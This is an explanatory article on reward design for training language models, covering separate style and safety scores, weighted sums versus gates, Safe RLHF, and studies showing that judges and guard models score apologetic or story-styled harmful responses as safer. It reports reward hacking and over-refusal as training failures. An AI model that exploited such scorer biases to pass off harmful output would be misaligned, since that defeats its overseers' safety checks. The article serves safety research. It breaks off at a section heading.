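# Separating writing style from safety in the rewards used to train language models

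## How a response is scored, and what can go wrong when style and safety share one number

Developers who separate style from safety use two scores for each response when training a language model. One measures the quality of the writing, and the other measures whether the response breaks a rule, such as one about private information or hateful language. The developer decides how to combine them. The alternative is a single score for the whole response, which mixes the two judgments from the start.

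Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model writes responses, receives a score for each, and changes so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or a piece of code, but it can't check a birthday speech the same way. The speech's score has to approximate a reader's overall judgment, which depends on both wording and content. If good wording raises the score more than breaking a rule lowers it, training makes rule-breaking more common.

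### From a response to a training signal

Researchers call the model in training the policy. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*, describe training as a loop in which the policy generates responses to a set of prompts, a reward function scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to raise the expected score. The adjusted policy then generates the next batch of responses. The reward function usually gives each response a single score, even when the response is a page long.

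For open-ended requests that number usually comes from another model. A reward model is a language model with a small added layer that outputs a score in place of text, and it learns from comparisons in which people read two responses to the same prompt and pick one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the standard way of turning such choices into scores, the Bradley–Terry model. Under this model the probability that a reader prefers response *i* to response *j* depends only on the gap between their scores:

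$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen over the other. If the scores differ by 1, the higher-scored response has a probability of about 73%, and if they differ by 2, about 88%. Developers fit the reward model so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score of 1.4 means little without other responses' scores for comparison.

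The other common scorer is an LLM judge, a language model that developers prompt to grade or compare responses. The textbook reproduces the judge prompt from MT-Bench, an early evaluation of chat models. The prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider, but not safety. Some developers instead give the judge a rubric, a written list of criteria to check one at a time.

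A score by itself does not settle what training will do to a response. That depends on the advantage, which is how much better or worse the response scored than the others in the comparison. A positive advantage makes the response more likely in future and a negative one makes it less likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), computes the advantage within a group. The policy writes *G* responses to one prompt, the scorer assigns them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, and each response receives

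$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Even a poor response gets a positive advantage if it scores above the average of its group. GRPO in this form also gives every token (a word or fragment of a word) in a response the same advantage. If a response with one harmful sentence scores above average, training makes that sentence more likely along with the rest.

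Because the sign of the advantage matters so much, a scorer can look adequate on aggregate measures and still mislead. Zhang and colleagues cite AgentOmnia, which assesses candidate reward models partly by how often they get that sign wrong.

### Style, helpfulness and safety

Stylistic quality covers a response's fluency, tone, structure, length and formatting, but not what the response discloses or enables. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, makes a similar distinction. Its judge gives a set of four responses one score for how much they differ in tone, structure, length, level of detail and technicality, and another for how much they agree in substance.

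Helpfulness, unlike style, is about whether the response does what the person needed. A one-line computer command can be entirely helpful with almost no style, and a well-written paragraph can fail to answer the question. Safety is about harm, and a response is unsafe when it discloses, encourages or enables something that a rule forbids. The rule is a safety boundary if no other merit of the response can excuse breaking it.

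Published work often treats style and helpfulness as the same thing. *SafeSteer* (2025), a study of steering models away from unsafe text, treats "high quality" and "helpful" as a single requirement. It separates that requirement from safety, and describes the extreme case of a model that follows a harmful instruction and produces unsafe text that scores high on text quality. Because style and helpfulness are different, a finding about helpfulness and safety need not hold for style and safety.

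Level of detail is hard to classify as style or safety, because it is partly a matter of taste in a recipe but may be the whole danger in an answer about building a weapon. *RM-OPD* (2026), which describes a method for training models that judge responses, includes this in its safety instructions: "Specificity can be the harm itself." The judge is instructed to score what a response delivers and disregard how it presents itself, so a disclaimer or an apology earns nothing if the harmful method follows it. The judge must also count over-refusal, meaning declining a request the model could have answered safely, as a real failure.

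Safety failures differ among themselves, and a developer can score each kind separately:

- A privacy failure discloses personal information without a proper basis, as when a response gives a stranger someone's home address.
- Bias means treating people according to a stereotype of their group. A model might write two reference letters from identical records and praise the man for brilliance and the woman for warmth.
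- Toxicity is abusive, demeaning or threatening language, for instance a customer-service reply that calls the customer an idiot.
- A legality failure breaks the law or helps the user to break it. Instructions for bypassing an electricity meter would be one.

Safety categories differ between papers. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), an LLM judge scores toxicity from 1 to 5 using a definition that includes biased statements about race, gender or religion, so a single remark could lose marks for both toxicity and bias. *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a judge with a separate prompt for each of ten facets of safety, and its wrongdoing facet covers crime, weapons and invasion of privacy. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (2025) puts copyright violation in its own category, separate from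 hate speech and bias.

Even if the dimensions did not overlap, their scores would not share a unit. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025), which measures how a defence against one risk affects others, cautions against comparing absolute scores across dimensions because they measure different kinds of behaviour. A 0.8 for privacy and a 0.8 for toxicity are not equal amounts of safety, so any formula that adds them assumes how much a point on one scale is worth relative to a point on the other.

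### Preferences, boundaries and the weighted sum

Many qualities of a response can be traded against each other harmlessly. A writer can give up a little elegance for a little more clarity, and most readers will be content with either version. But no amount of wit makes up for publishing somebody's diagnosis. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, contains a similar division. Anthropic wants the model to weigh most considerations together in a holistic judgment, but sets apart some hard constraints, which are things the model should never do. The document does not give a reward formula, but a reward formula has to represent the same difference somehow.

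Turning several scores into one number is called scalarisation, and the simplest method is a weighted sum. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes this as the default for rubrics. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the usual form. Each prompt has *k* criteria, criterion *j* has weight $w_j$, and the judge returns $c_j = 1$ if the response satisfies it and 0 if not:

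$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Gunjal and colleagues say that one rubric should cover both style and safety, among other things. They weight each criterion by priority, with 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall, 0.7 for an important criterion and 0.3 for an optional one. Falling into a pitfall therefore lowers the score as much as missing three optional criteria. If the pitfall is a safety failure and the optional criteria concern style, a polished, unsafe response can score the same as a plain, safe one. A larger weight makes a failure harder to offset, but meeting enough other criteria can still offset it.

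Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence either. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* points out that a judge can correctly score good responses above bad ones on two criteria, but by a wide margin on one and a narrow margin on the other, and the criterion with the wider margin then affects the total more. Normalising each score before adding can reduce such imbalances, but because the scores are still summed, a high score on one criterion can offset a low score on another.

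Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed weighted sum is often the wrong tool for a non-negotiable requirement, mainly because a weight sets how much of one quality can be traded for another but not the level the model must reach. A language model that is supposed to produce no unsafe responses may end up producing a few in exchange for a modest gain in helpfulness, and the formula will not flag the trade. Their example concerns helpfulness, but the arithmetic is the same for style. A developer who lowers the safety weight relaxes the requirement, though the change can look like routine tuning.

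Finding a good weight can also take many training runs, and sometimes no good weight exists. Ramirez and colleagues describe a network that had to have half its parameters set to zero; reaching that target by adjusting a penalty took seven full training runs. They also give a small mathematical example in which no weight works. Suppose one wants to minimise $\cos x$ for *x* between 0 and π/2, while keeping $\sin x$ no higher than some limit between 0 and 1. The solution is the point where $\sin x$ equals the limit. Replacing the limit with a penalty means minimising $\cos x + c \sin x$ instead. For any weight *c* below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where $\sin x = 1$ and exceeds the limit. For any *c* above 1, the minimum is at 0, where $\sin x$ is within the limit but $\cos x$ is at its maximum.

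A safety weight might behave like this, with a policy that leaks on one side of some threshold and refuses everything on the other, but the example does not establish that language models do so. In convex problems, where the objective and constraints have a suitably simple shape, a correct weight exists, though it still has to be found. Ramirez and colleagues also accept that a weighted sum may be better for soft preferences, and that a constraint satisfied in training can still be violated on new data.

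### The toast

In an invented example, a user asks for a funny toast about a neighbour, and the policy writes four responses. Response A is polished but reveals the neighbour's medical diagnosis. B is plain and safe, C is polished and safe, and D declines to write a toast. A judge scores each response from 0 to 1 on style, privacy, bias, toxicity and legality. Every safety score is 1 except A's privacy score, which is 0. The developer gives style a weight of 0.5 and each of the four safety dimensions a weight of 0.125, so style and safety count equally.

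| Response | Style | Lowest safety score | Weighted sum | Distance from mean (0.775) | Style × lowest safety score | Distance from mean (0.3875) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: polished, leaks diagnosis | 0.9 | 0 | 0.825 | +0.05 | 0 | −0.3875 |
| B: plain, safe | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.025 | 0.5 | +0.1125 |
| C: polished, safe | 0.85 | 1 | 0.925 | +0.15 | 0.85 | +0.4625 |
| D: refuses | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | −0.175 | 0.2 | −0.1875 |

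Response A's weighted sum is 0.825, from 0.5 × 0.9 for style plus 0.125 × 3 for the three safety dimensions it passes. The group average is 0.775, so A has a positive advantage even though it leaks a diagnosis, and the plain, safe toast has a negative one. GRPO divides these advantages by the standard deviation, which changes their sizes but not their signs. Response C scores highest and the policy will learn most from it, but the policy will also learn to write toasts that leak a diagnosis, as A does.

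The obvious fix is to increase the privacy weight. With the other weights unchanged, A's advantage turns negative once the privacy weight passes about 0.19, but that threshold depends on the other responses in the group. If B and C had been refusals like D, the weight would have had to exceed 0.35. To guarantee that a leak never outranks a response that breaks no rule, the developer would need a privacy weight larger than the total weight on style, at which point the sum acts as a gate.

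A gate is a rule that withholds or cancels reward when a safety score fails, whatever the other scores are. The table's last two columns apply a simple gate that multiplies style by the lowest safety score. A's reward falls to 0 and B's stays at 0.5, which moves A below the group average and B above it. The refusal is below average with or without the gate, so in this group the gate does not teach the policy to refuse.

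Multiplication works as a gate only if a failing score is zero. If a lenient judge had given A 0.6 for privacy because the toast mentioned the illness only in passing, A would have scored 0.54. The mean would have been 0.5225, so A, which leaks the illness, would again have had a positive advantage and the safe toast a negative one. A developer who wants a firm boundary has to set a threshold and score everything below it as zero.

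### Gates in published rewards

*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on banking tasks, uses a firm gate. It multiplies the weighted sum by *G*, which is 1 if the agent meets every mandatory requirement and 0 otherwise. Its code for single-turn tasks instead subtracts 1 for each failed mandatory criterion and raises any negative result to zero. Both methods give the same score because the weighted sum never exceeds 1. The subtracted penalty is another form of the oversized privacy weight in the toast example.

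Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, train a model that answers questions about images. They object to a plain sum of scores because it makes all gains "mutually compensatory". Their reward drops to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria receive only partial credit. A second gate cancels the reward if the response gets stuck repeating itself or mixes languages, so a developer can treat faults of form as hard limits too. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) combines style and safety more directly. It multiplies a judge's safety score by a zero-or-one score for correct structure and coherent text, so a safe but garbled response earns nothing. The writing score enforces a minimum standard and does not reward polish beyond it.

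Other designs score each dimension separately but then combine the scores, which limits the benefit of separating them if high scores can offset low ones. In *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer agents, breaking a strict criterion results in a penalty score for that criterion's dimension. The method then takes a weighted average of the dimension scores, so high scores elsewhere can still make up some of the loss. *AUDITPLAN* (2026) describes a baseline that uses fixed weights to add up separate rewards for safety, leaks of confidential text, planning, helpfulness and format. According to the paper, that sum still allowed a policy that refuses broadly while mislabelling the threat.

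The best evidence here on the effect of that last step comes from medicine. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on clinical questions, with a weighted sum of rubric criteria as the reward. The model's score for covering the points in a rubric rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score for appropriateness, measured on physician-written criteria held out of training, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model wrote four times as much as before, and in one emergency case the advice to call an ambulance first appeared after 2,165 characters. In a weighted sum, a reminder to stay hydrated can add as much to the reward as a correct decision about urgency, and it is much easier to produce.

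The researchers then kept the wording of the criteria but gave credit for a group only when all its criteria held. This recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none, which suggests that length was a result of the problem rather than its cause. Their full method, which rewrites each group and adds a condition that cancels its credit, reached 36.8, still far below the untrained model. The experiment set completeness against sound clinical priorities, so it does not directly test style against safety. An LLM judge also applied the physicians' criteria. Still, the experiment shows compensation in a trained model, while the toast example is only hypothetical.

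### The single learned score

The toast calculation could be repaired because it had a privacy score. A reward model that learns from preferences between whole responses has no separate privacy score. Suppose annotators compared A with C and preferred C. They may have objected to the diagnosis in A, or they may have liked C's closing joke. The dataset records only that C won. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the gap between the two scores, so a reward model that rewards the joke fits this comparison as well as one that penalizes the diagnosis.

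If the safer response in most pairs is also better written, a reward model may learn to treat polish as a sign of safety and give A a high score. Gunjal and colleagues note that preference-based reward models tend to overfit superficial features such as length and formatting. The next section covers measurements of direct confusion between style and safety. A developer who finds diagnoses in the toasts cannot raise a privacy weight or add a privacy gate in such a model, so the remedies are to collect new comparisons or add a second scorer. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses more than one scorer. It keeps an overall score for qualities such as coherence, uses rubrics for each prompt's particular requirements, and checks strict rules with code where possible.

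A single overall rating can work better than a weighted sum of separate scores. Gunjal and colleagues compared their weighted sum with a judge that read the whole rubric and returned one rating, and the single rating gave stronger results across their medical and scientific tests. However, that judge was given the criteria, unlike a reward model trained only on preferences, and the tests did not isolate safety from style. Zhang and colleagues note that separate rewards make trade-offs explicit, but warn that each new component is also something the policy can exploit. They cite work by Sun and Kazakov on models that answer questions by querying a database of linked facts. The model could earn a reward for mentioning retrieved items by making one query, copying an item from the result into its answer, and stopping.

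## Reward models and judges that mistake style for safety

A reward model's single score doesn't show how much of it comes from writing style and how much from safety. Researchers can estimate the shares by labelling the features of many responses and checking which features go with higher scores. They can also reword a response without changing its content and see whether the score or verdict changes. Rewording is the better test of whether style is being mistaken for safety. Eloquence may reasonably raise a reward model's score, but a safety verdict shouldn't change because a response sounds more cheerful or apologetic.

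The experiments below measure or vary style itself, so most of their results concern style and safety rather than helpfulness and safety.

### The weights in one reward model

Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, studied a small open reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. Its training data included hh-rlhf, a dataset from Anthropic in which people chose between two responses, with helpfulness and harmlessness as the aims. Revel and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo label the responses in all 160,800 pairs for features such as whether each was harmless, broke someone's privacy or was eloquent. They then fitted a regression:

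$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon$$

$r(t)$ is the reward model's score for a response *t* in pair *i*, and $t(\tau)$ is 1 if the response has feature τ and 0 if it doesn't. The constant $\alpha_i$ captures what the two responses in a pair share, mainly the prompt, and ε is the part of the score that the features don't explain. The weight $\beta_\tau$ is how many points the score rises when a response has feature τ and its other labels stay the same. Sentiment has three levels (negative, neutral and positive), so its weight applies to each step up.

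The longer version of the paper, *SEAL* (2024), lists the weights for this model and for an earlier one that had trained only on other datasets, before hh-rlhf:

| Feature of the response | Weight before hh-rlhf | Weight after hh-rlhf |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | +2.09 |
| Helpful | +0.79 | +1.08 |
| Eloquent | +1.40 | +0.81 |
| Sentiment (per step) | +0.59 | +0.77 |
| Refuses the request | −0.12 | +0.61 |
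| Breaks privacy | +0.50 | −1.10 |
| Sexually explicit | +0.20 | −0.62 |
| Discriminatory | −0.02 | −0.21 |

Training on hh-rlhf mostly had the intended effect. Harmlessness went from a penalty to the largest bonus, a privacy breach went from a bonus to a penalty, and the weight on eloquence fell by about 40%. Style still counted for a good deal afterwards. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.81 gives an eloquent response a 69% chance of beating an otherwise identical plain one, compared with 89% for a harmless response against a harmful one.

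Eloquence and a step up in sentiment together add 1.58 points, more than the 1.10 that a privacy breach subtracts. If the response also loses its "harmless" label, the total loss is 3.19 points, which is more than the gain from style. Style is therefore more likely to outweigh a breach that looks harmless overall, such as a diagnosis mentioned fondly in a toast.

These weights show that the score combines style and safety, but not that the model mistakes one for the other. Revel and colleagues came closer to testing that by having another language model, Mistral 7B, reword a random 1% of the pairs. They told it to change only vocabulary and grammar and to keep any unsafe content. The reward model agreed with the human choice in 74% of pairs before the rewording and 71% after.

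The researchers then looked at responses whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels still held after the rewording. Changes in eloquence had no detectable effect on the reward model's agreement with people. But when the rejected response became more positive, or the preferred one less positive, the odds of a new disagreement rose by 10 to 13%. This effect is small, and a new disagreement need not be a safety error, because people judged these pairs on helpfulness as well as harmlessness.

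The style labels are also the least reliable part of the study. When Revel and colleagues had two smaller models relabel a sample, the new harmlessness labels largely agreed with GPT-4 Turbo's, but some of the new eloquence and sentiment labels had no correlation with GPT-4 Turbo's. The weight of 0.81 therefore depends on GPT-4 Turbo's eloquence labels, and another labeller might have produced a different figure.

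### Judges and the apology

The OpenAssistant model learned from general preferences, so some weight on good writing is no surprise. An LLM judge with instructions to pick the safer of two responses has a narrower task. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested eleven such judges on 2,303 pairs of responses. The prompts concerned toxicity, misinformation, self-harm, sexually explicit content and child sexual abuse material. The researchers altered the responses in four ways that they considered irrelevant to safety:

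- For the apology, they added an opening line in which the chatbot says it is sorry and cannot respond. The full original response followed.
- For the citation, they added a claim to rest on Wikipedia and academic research, with an invented source at the end.
- For verbosity, a language model paraphrased the response at greater length without adding information.
- For the offer of other help, they added a closing line asking whether the user needed anything else.

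In one test, each judge compared a response with an altered copy of that response, and the correct answer was a tie. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the altered copy won minus the percentage that the original won. The other test was closer to ordinary use. The judge compared responses from two different models, and the researchers altered all the responses from one of them and measured the change in that model's win rate in percentage points. Each cell of the table lists the tie-test score first, then the change in win rate.

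| Judge | Apology | Citation | Verbosity | Offer of help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 / +15 | −10 / −3 | −25 / −1 | −14 / 0 |
| GPT-4o | +83 / +13 | −4 / −7 | −14 / −1 | 0 / 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | +76 / +12 | −7 / −5 | −9 / −1 | +2 / 0 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 / +10 | −16 / −5 | −12 / −1 | +10 / +1 |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 / +6 | −19 / 0 | +8 / 0 | +5 / +1 |
| Llama 3 8B | +48 / +12 | +2 / −1 | +1 / 0 | −1 / −1 |
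| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 / +4 | −4 / 0 | −5 / 0 | −17 / −1 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | +40 / +5 | −9 / −5 | −22 / −2 | +2 / +2 |
| Mistral Large | +39 / +1 | −3 / −5 | −5 / −1 | 0 / 0 |
| Command R Plus | −2 / +1 | −2 / −1 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Command R | −49 / −8 | −48 / −8 | +8 / −1 | −4 / 0 |

Nine of the eleven judges favoured the copy with the apology, and GPT-4 Turbo did so almost every time. Command R tended to favour the copy without it, and Command R Plus showed almost no preference. The tie test exaggerates the practical effect, because a slight preference can decide every comparison when the two texts are otherwise identical. When the responses differed in other ways, the apology changed win rates by at most 15 points, though that could still affect which of two similar models looks safer.

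The other alterations mattered less. Fake citations tended to make a response look less safe, and verbosity changed win rates by at most 2 points. The order of the two responses affected some judges more than any change of wording did, shifting win rates by 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku.

The apology includes a false statement that the chatbot won't answer, so it isn't purely a matter of tone. A judge that gives weight to that statement is scoring the response's description of itself, which the *RM-OPD* instructions forbid.

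Developers usually check a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people, but that check wouldn't have caught this problem. Llama 3 70B agreed with people most often (71%) yet strongly preferred apologies, while Command R Plus, the judge least affected by the alterations, tied for the lowest agreement (62%). The human verdicts weren't free of style either, because Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant encouraged annotators to choose the higher-quality response when two were equally safe. A judge can therefore match some of these "safety" verdicts by recognising quality.

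The researchers also tried a majority vote of three judges, chosen partly for their opposing biases. The vote reduced the effects, but apologies and order still influenced the result. They suggest asking narrower questions, such as whether a response contains misinformation, but did not test this. All eleven judges date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are weak evidence of how a current judge would score. Among them, larger models were not consistently more robust than smaller ones.

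### Guard models and storytelling

A guard model is a classifier trained to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested whether style affects the labels given by four open guard models, using 100 responses, half of them unsafe. A language model rewrote each response as bullet points, as formal news and as a story, with instructions to keep its meaning, keywords and information. Human annotators who had not seen the original labels agreed with them on at least 99% of the responses in each style.

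Each cell below lists the missed-harm rate (the share of unsafe responses labelled safe), then the false-alarm rate (the share of safe responses labelled unsafe).

| Guard model | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.12 / 0.22 | 0.14 / 0.16 | 0.24 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.14 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.50 / 0.10 | 0.48 / 0.10 | 0.52 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.04 |
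| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.04 / 0.12 | 0.02 / 0.12 | 0.04 / 0.16 | 0.02 / 0.18 |
| WildGuard | 0.02 / 0.12 | 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.12 / 0.06 |

The HarmBench classifier missed 6 of the 50 unsafe responses in their original form and 18 when they were rewritten as stories. ShieldGemma's misses rose from 25 to 35, and WildGuard's rose from 1 to 6. Llama Guard 3's misses fell from 2 to 1, but its false alarms on safe responses rose from 6 to 9.

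Restyling sometimes helped. Bullet points improved the overall accuracy of all four guard models, though only by one or two responses in a hundred, and the news style improved WildGuard's by one. With storytelling, the three models that missed more harm also raised fewer false alarms. They labelled more responses safe whether or not the content was harmful, so they had not simply become worse at reading stories. This is what one would expect if they treated a literary tone as a sign of safety.

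In this small sample, a change of 0.02 in either rate is a single response, so most of the bullet-point and news results could be noise. The increases of 12 and 10 missed responses for the HarmBench classifier and ShieldGemma are harder to attribute to noise. The human labels also had only two values, safe and unsafe. If a story kept the harmful idea but made the practical steps vaguer, its label would stay the same even though the response had become less dangerous, and some of the guard models' leniency would be justified.

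### Whether people reward cautious language

Reward models learn from people's choices, so a preference for safe-sounding text could also come from the data. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) examined this in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. In it, 1,396 people said how important safety and six other qualities of AI responses were to them. They then rated responses from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100, usually seeing several answers to the same prompt.

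Chen and colleagues counted cautious phrases, such as "be careful" and "consult a", in each response. Among answers to the same prompt, a one-standard-deviation increase in these phrases was associated with a rating change of 0.05 points (standard error 0.16), which is indistinguishable from zero. A one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher (standard error 0.31), and the same increase in refusal or disclaimer language with a rating 2.14 points lower (standard error 0.20).

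People who gave safety a higher priority than other qualities did not clearly reward caution more. For each standard deviation of extra priority, the weight on cautious phrases rose by 0.20 points (standard error 0.17), so the data are compatible with no difference or with a rise of about half a point. The penalty for refusal language shrank by 0.40 points (standard error 0.22), which was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. Even if that estimate is right, a penalty of 1.74 points would remain.

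However, people who said they gave safety a higher priority did give relatively better ratings to models that other participants had perceived as safe (an estimate of 0.88, with a standard error of 0.27). They seem to have responded to something about those models that a count of cautious phrases doesn't capture. The count is crude because it includes words like "risk" and "harmful" whether or not a warning was appropriate.

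Cautious phrases also had almost no association with how safe participants thought their chosen response was. Of the twelve measured features, coherence (the absence of cut-off endings, repetition and invented dialogue) had the strongest association, at only 0.04 standard deviations. Perceived-safety ratings averaged 85 out of 100, which left little room for differences to appear. This evidence suggests that safe-sounding openings influenced these participants much less than they influenced the judges, but the participants did give longer responses much higher ratings. A reward model trained on such ratings could learn to reward length even if nothing went wrong in training.

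### When a safety score contains style

Style can therefore still affect the safety score even when developers score safety separately. In the toast example, the gate reduced the reward for response A, the polished toast that leaked the diagnosis, to zero. Suppose A now opens by apologising that it can't share private details, then reveals the diagnosis anyway. If the judge believes the apology and raises the privacy score from 0 to 1, A's reward becomes its full style score of 0.9. This is the highest reward in the group, above the 0.85 for the polished, safe toast, so training would reinforce both the apology and the leak.

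Wrongly flagging safe responses would also affect training. Llama Guard 3 flagged more safe responses after they were rewritten as stories, so a gate based on its labels would cancel the reward for some harmless stories. The policy might then learn to avoid storytelling without becoming safer.

The effect of such a bias depends on what the policy writes. Under GRPO, a bonus for apologies changes the advantages only if some responses in a group apologise and others don't. A policy that never writes responses that apologise while leaking information would never be rewarded for one.

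None of the studies of reward models, judges and guard models trained a policy on the scores it examined. Revel and colleagues scored an existing dataset and a reworded sample of it, and the other researchers altered finished responses. Training could magnify a small bias, because a policy can learn to produce more of whatever scores well, or the policy might never learn to exploit the bias. Correcting a known style bias would not rule out other forms of reward hacking.

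In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) tested how training changes a model's behaviour, though they did not use a reward. They fine-tuned language models to imitate harmless examples written in a particular style, such as lists or poems. The models became more likely to comply with harmful requests that asked for the same style. Adding a small amount of safety data in the matching style largely prevented this.

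The experiment concerns associations that a policy learns from examples, so it can't show what a biased safety score would do in reinforcement learning. A similar remedy might still help scorers. A developer could train or test a guard model on safe and unsafe responses in every style the policy is likely to use, although Xiao and colleagues did not try this.

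## Safe RLHF: a reward for helpfulness and a limit on harm

A developer who wants separate scores for quality and safety needs data with separate judgments of each. Safe RLHF, a method that researchers at Peking University released in 2023, separated the two at every stage, from the annotators' instructions to the training objective. Its quality score measures helpfulness, and style is only a part of helpfulness, so none of the results in this section isolates style.

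### Two precedents

Anthropic had already collected separate data on helpfulness and harm, though it trained a single reward model on both. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues asked crowdworkers to converse with a language model and choose between two responses at each turn. For one dataset, the workers asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful response. For the other, they tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful one. The first batch contained about 44,000 comparisons of helpfulness and 42,000 of harm.

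Reward models trained mainly on comparisons of helpfulness or of harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other kind. This makes sense because carrying out a harmful request is in one way more helpful than refusing it, while a refusal is harmless whatever the request was. Bai and colleagues found that a model trained on both datasets could learn to judge both qualities, and that larger models were less sensitive to the proportions of the two datasets. The policy still received a single number per response for helpfulness and harmlessness together.

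Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. According to *Llama 2* (2023), its report on a family of open chat models, helpfulness and safety sometimes conflict, which may make it hard for a single reward model to score both well. During reinforcement learning, a response's reward was its safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw out unsafe responses, or if that score was below 0.15. Otherwise, the reward was its helpfulness score. A high helpfulness score therefore couldn't offset a safety score below 0.15. The rule is still looser than a gate that sets the reward to zero. A response with a safety score of 0.10 receives 0.10, which beats a safe response to the same untagged prompt with a helpfulness score of 0.05. The threshold also caught only 55% of the unsafe responses in Meta's safety test set, so the rule relied heavily on the tags.

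The helpfulness reward model matched annotators' choices on safety comparisons almost as often as the safety reward model did, 62.8% of the time compared with 64.5%. Meta had mixed some safety comparisons into the helpfulness model's training data, which may explain the small gap.

### How Safe RLHF works

In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024), annotators first labelled each response as safe or unsafe. A safe response posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation, discrimination and financial crime. The annotators then compared pairs of responses to the same prompt, ranking them once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

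Annotators agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. They agreed 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on harmlessness, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference.

The guidelines defined helpfulness by a response's "clarity, relevance, and quality". This definition includes style, which partly determines clarity, as well as substance, such as relevance. In the serial-killer example, Dai and colleagues give better structure as one reason the harmful answer is more helpful. A reward model trained on these rankings therefore learns style and substance together.

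The reward model uses the ordinary Bradley–Terry method, whose scores have no natural zero. A limit on harm needs one, and the second model, called the cost model, gets it from the safety labels. For each pair, its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\log \sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the more harmful response, $y_l$ the less harmful one, and *s* is +1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term gives the more harmful response a higher cost. The other two push the costs of unsafe responses above zero and those of safe responses below it. Without those two terms, the model's scores matched the safety labels only 55% of the time, compared with 96% for the full version in the first round.

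Training then maximises average reward subject to a limit τ on average cost:

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] \le \tau$$

θ stands for the policy's parameters, *x* for a prompt and *y* for the policy's response. Dai and colleagues first wrote a stricter condition, under which every response must have a cost of zero or less. They replaced it with an average because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the safety of every possible response.

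To solve the constrained problem they used a Lagrangian, which turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called the multiplier:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0} \; \Big[ -\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] + \lambda \big( \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] - \tau \big) \Big]$$

The algorithm alternates between updating the policy and updating the multiplier. With $\bar{C}_k$ as a moving average of recent costs and α as a step size, the multiplier changes by

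$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln \lambda_k + \alpha \lambda_k (\bar{C}_k - \tau)$$

In the first round, λ started at 1, α was 0.01 and the limit was 0. An average cost of 2 would raise λ to about 1.02, and an average cost of −2 would lower it to about 0.98. The penalty per unit of cost grows while the policy exceeds the limit. Once the policy meets the limit, the penalty shrinks and helpfulness counts for relatively more. This addresses one of Ramirez and colleagues' objections to fixed weights, because the developer sets the level of safety and the algorithm searches for the weight.

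At any given step, however, the policy learns from a weighted sum. Suppose λ is 1, a harmful response has a reward of 6 and a cost of 2, and a safe one has a reward of 1 and a cost of −2. The harmful response scores 4 and the safe one 3, so training favours the harmful one. It favours the safe one only when λ is above 1.25.

### From Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3

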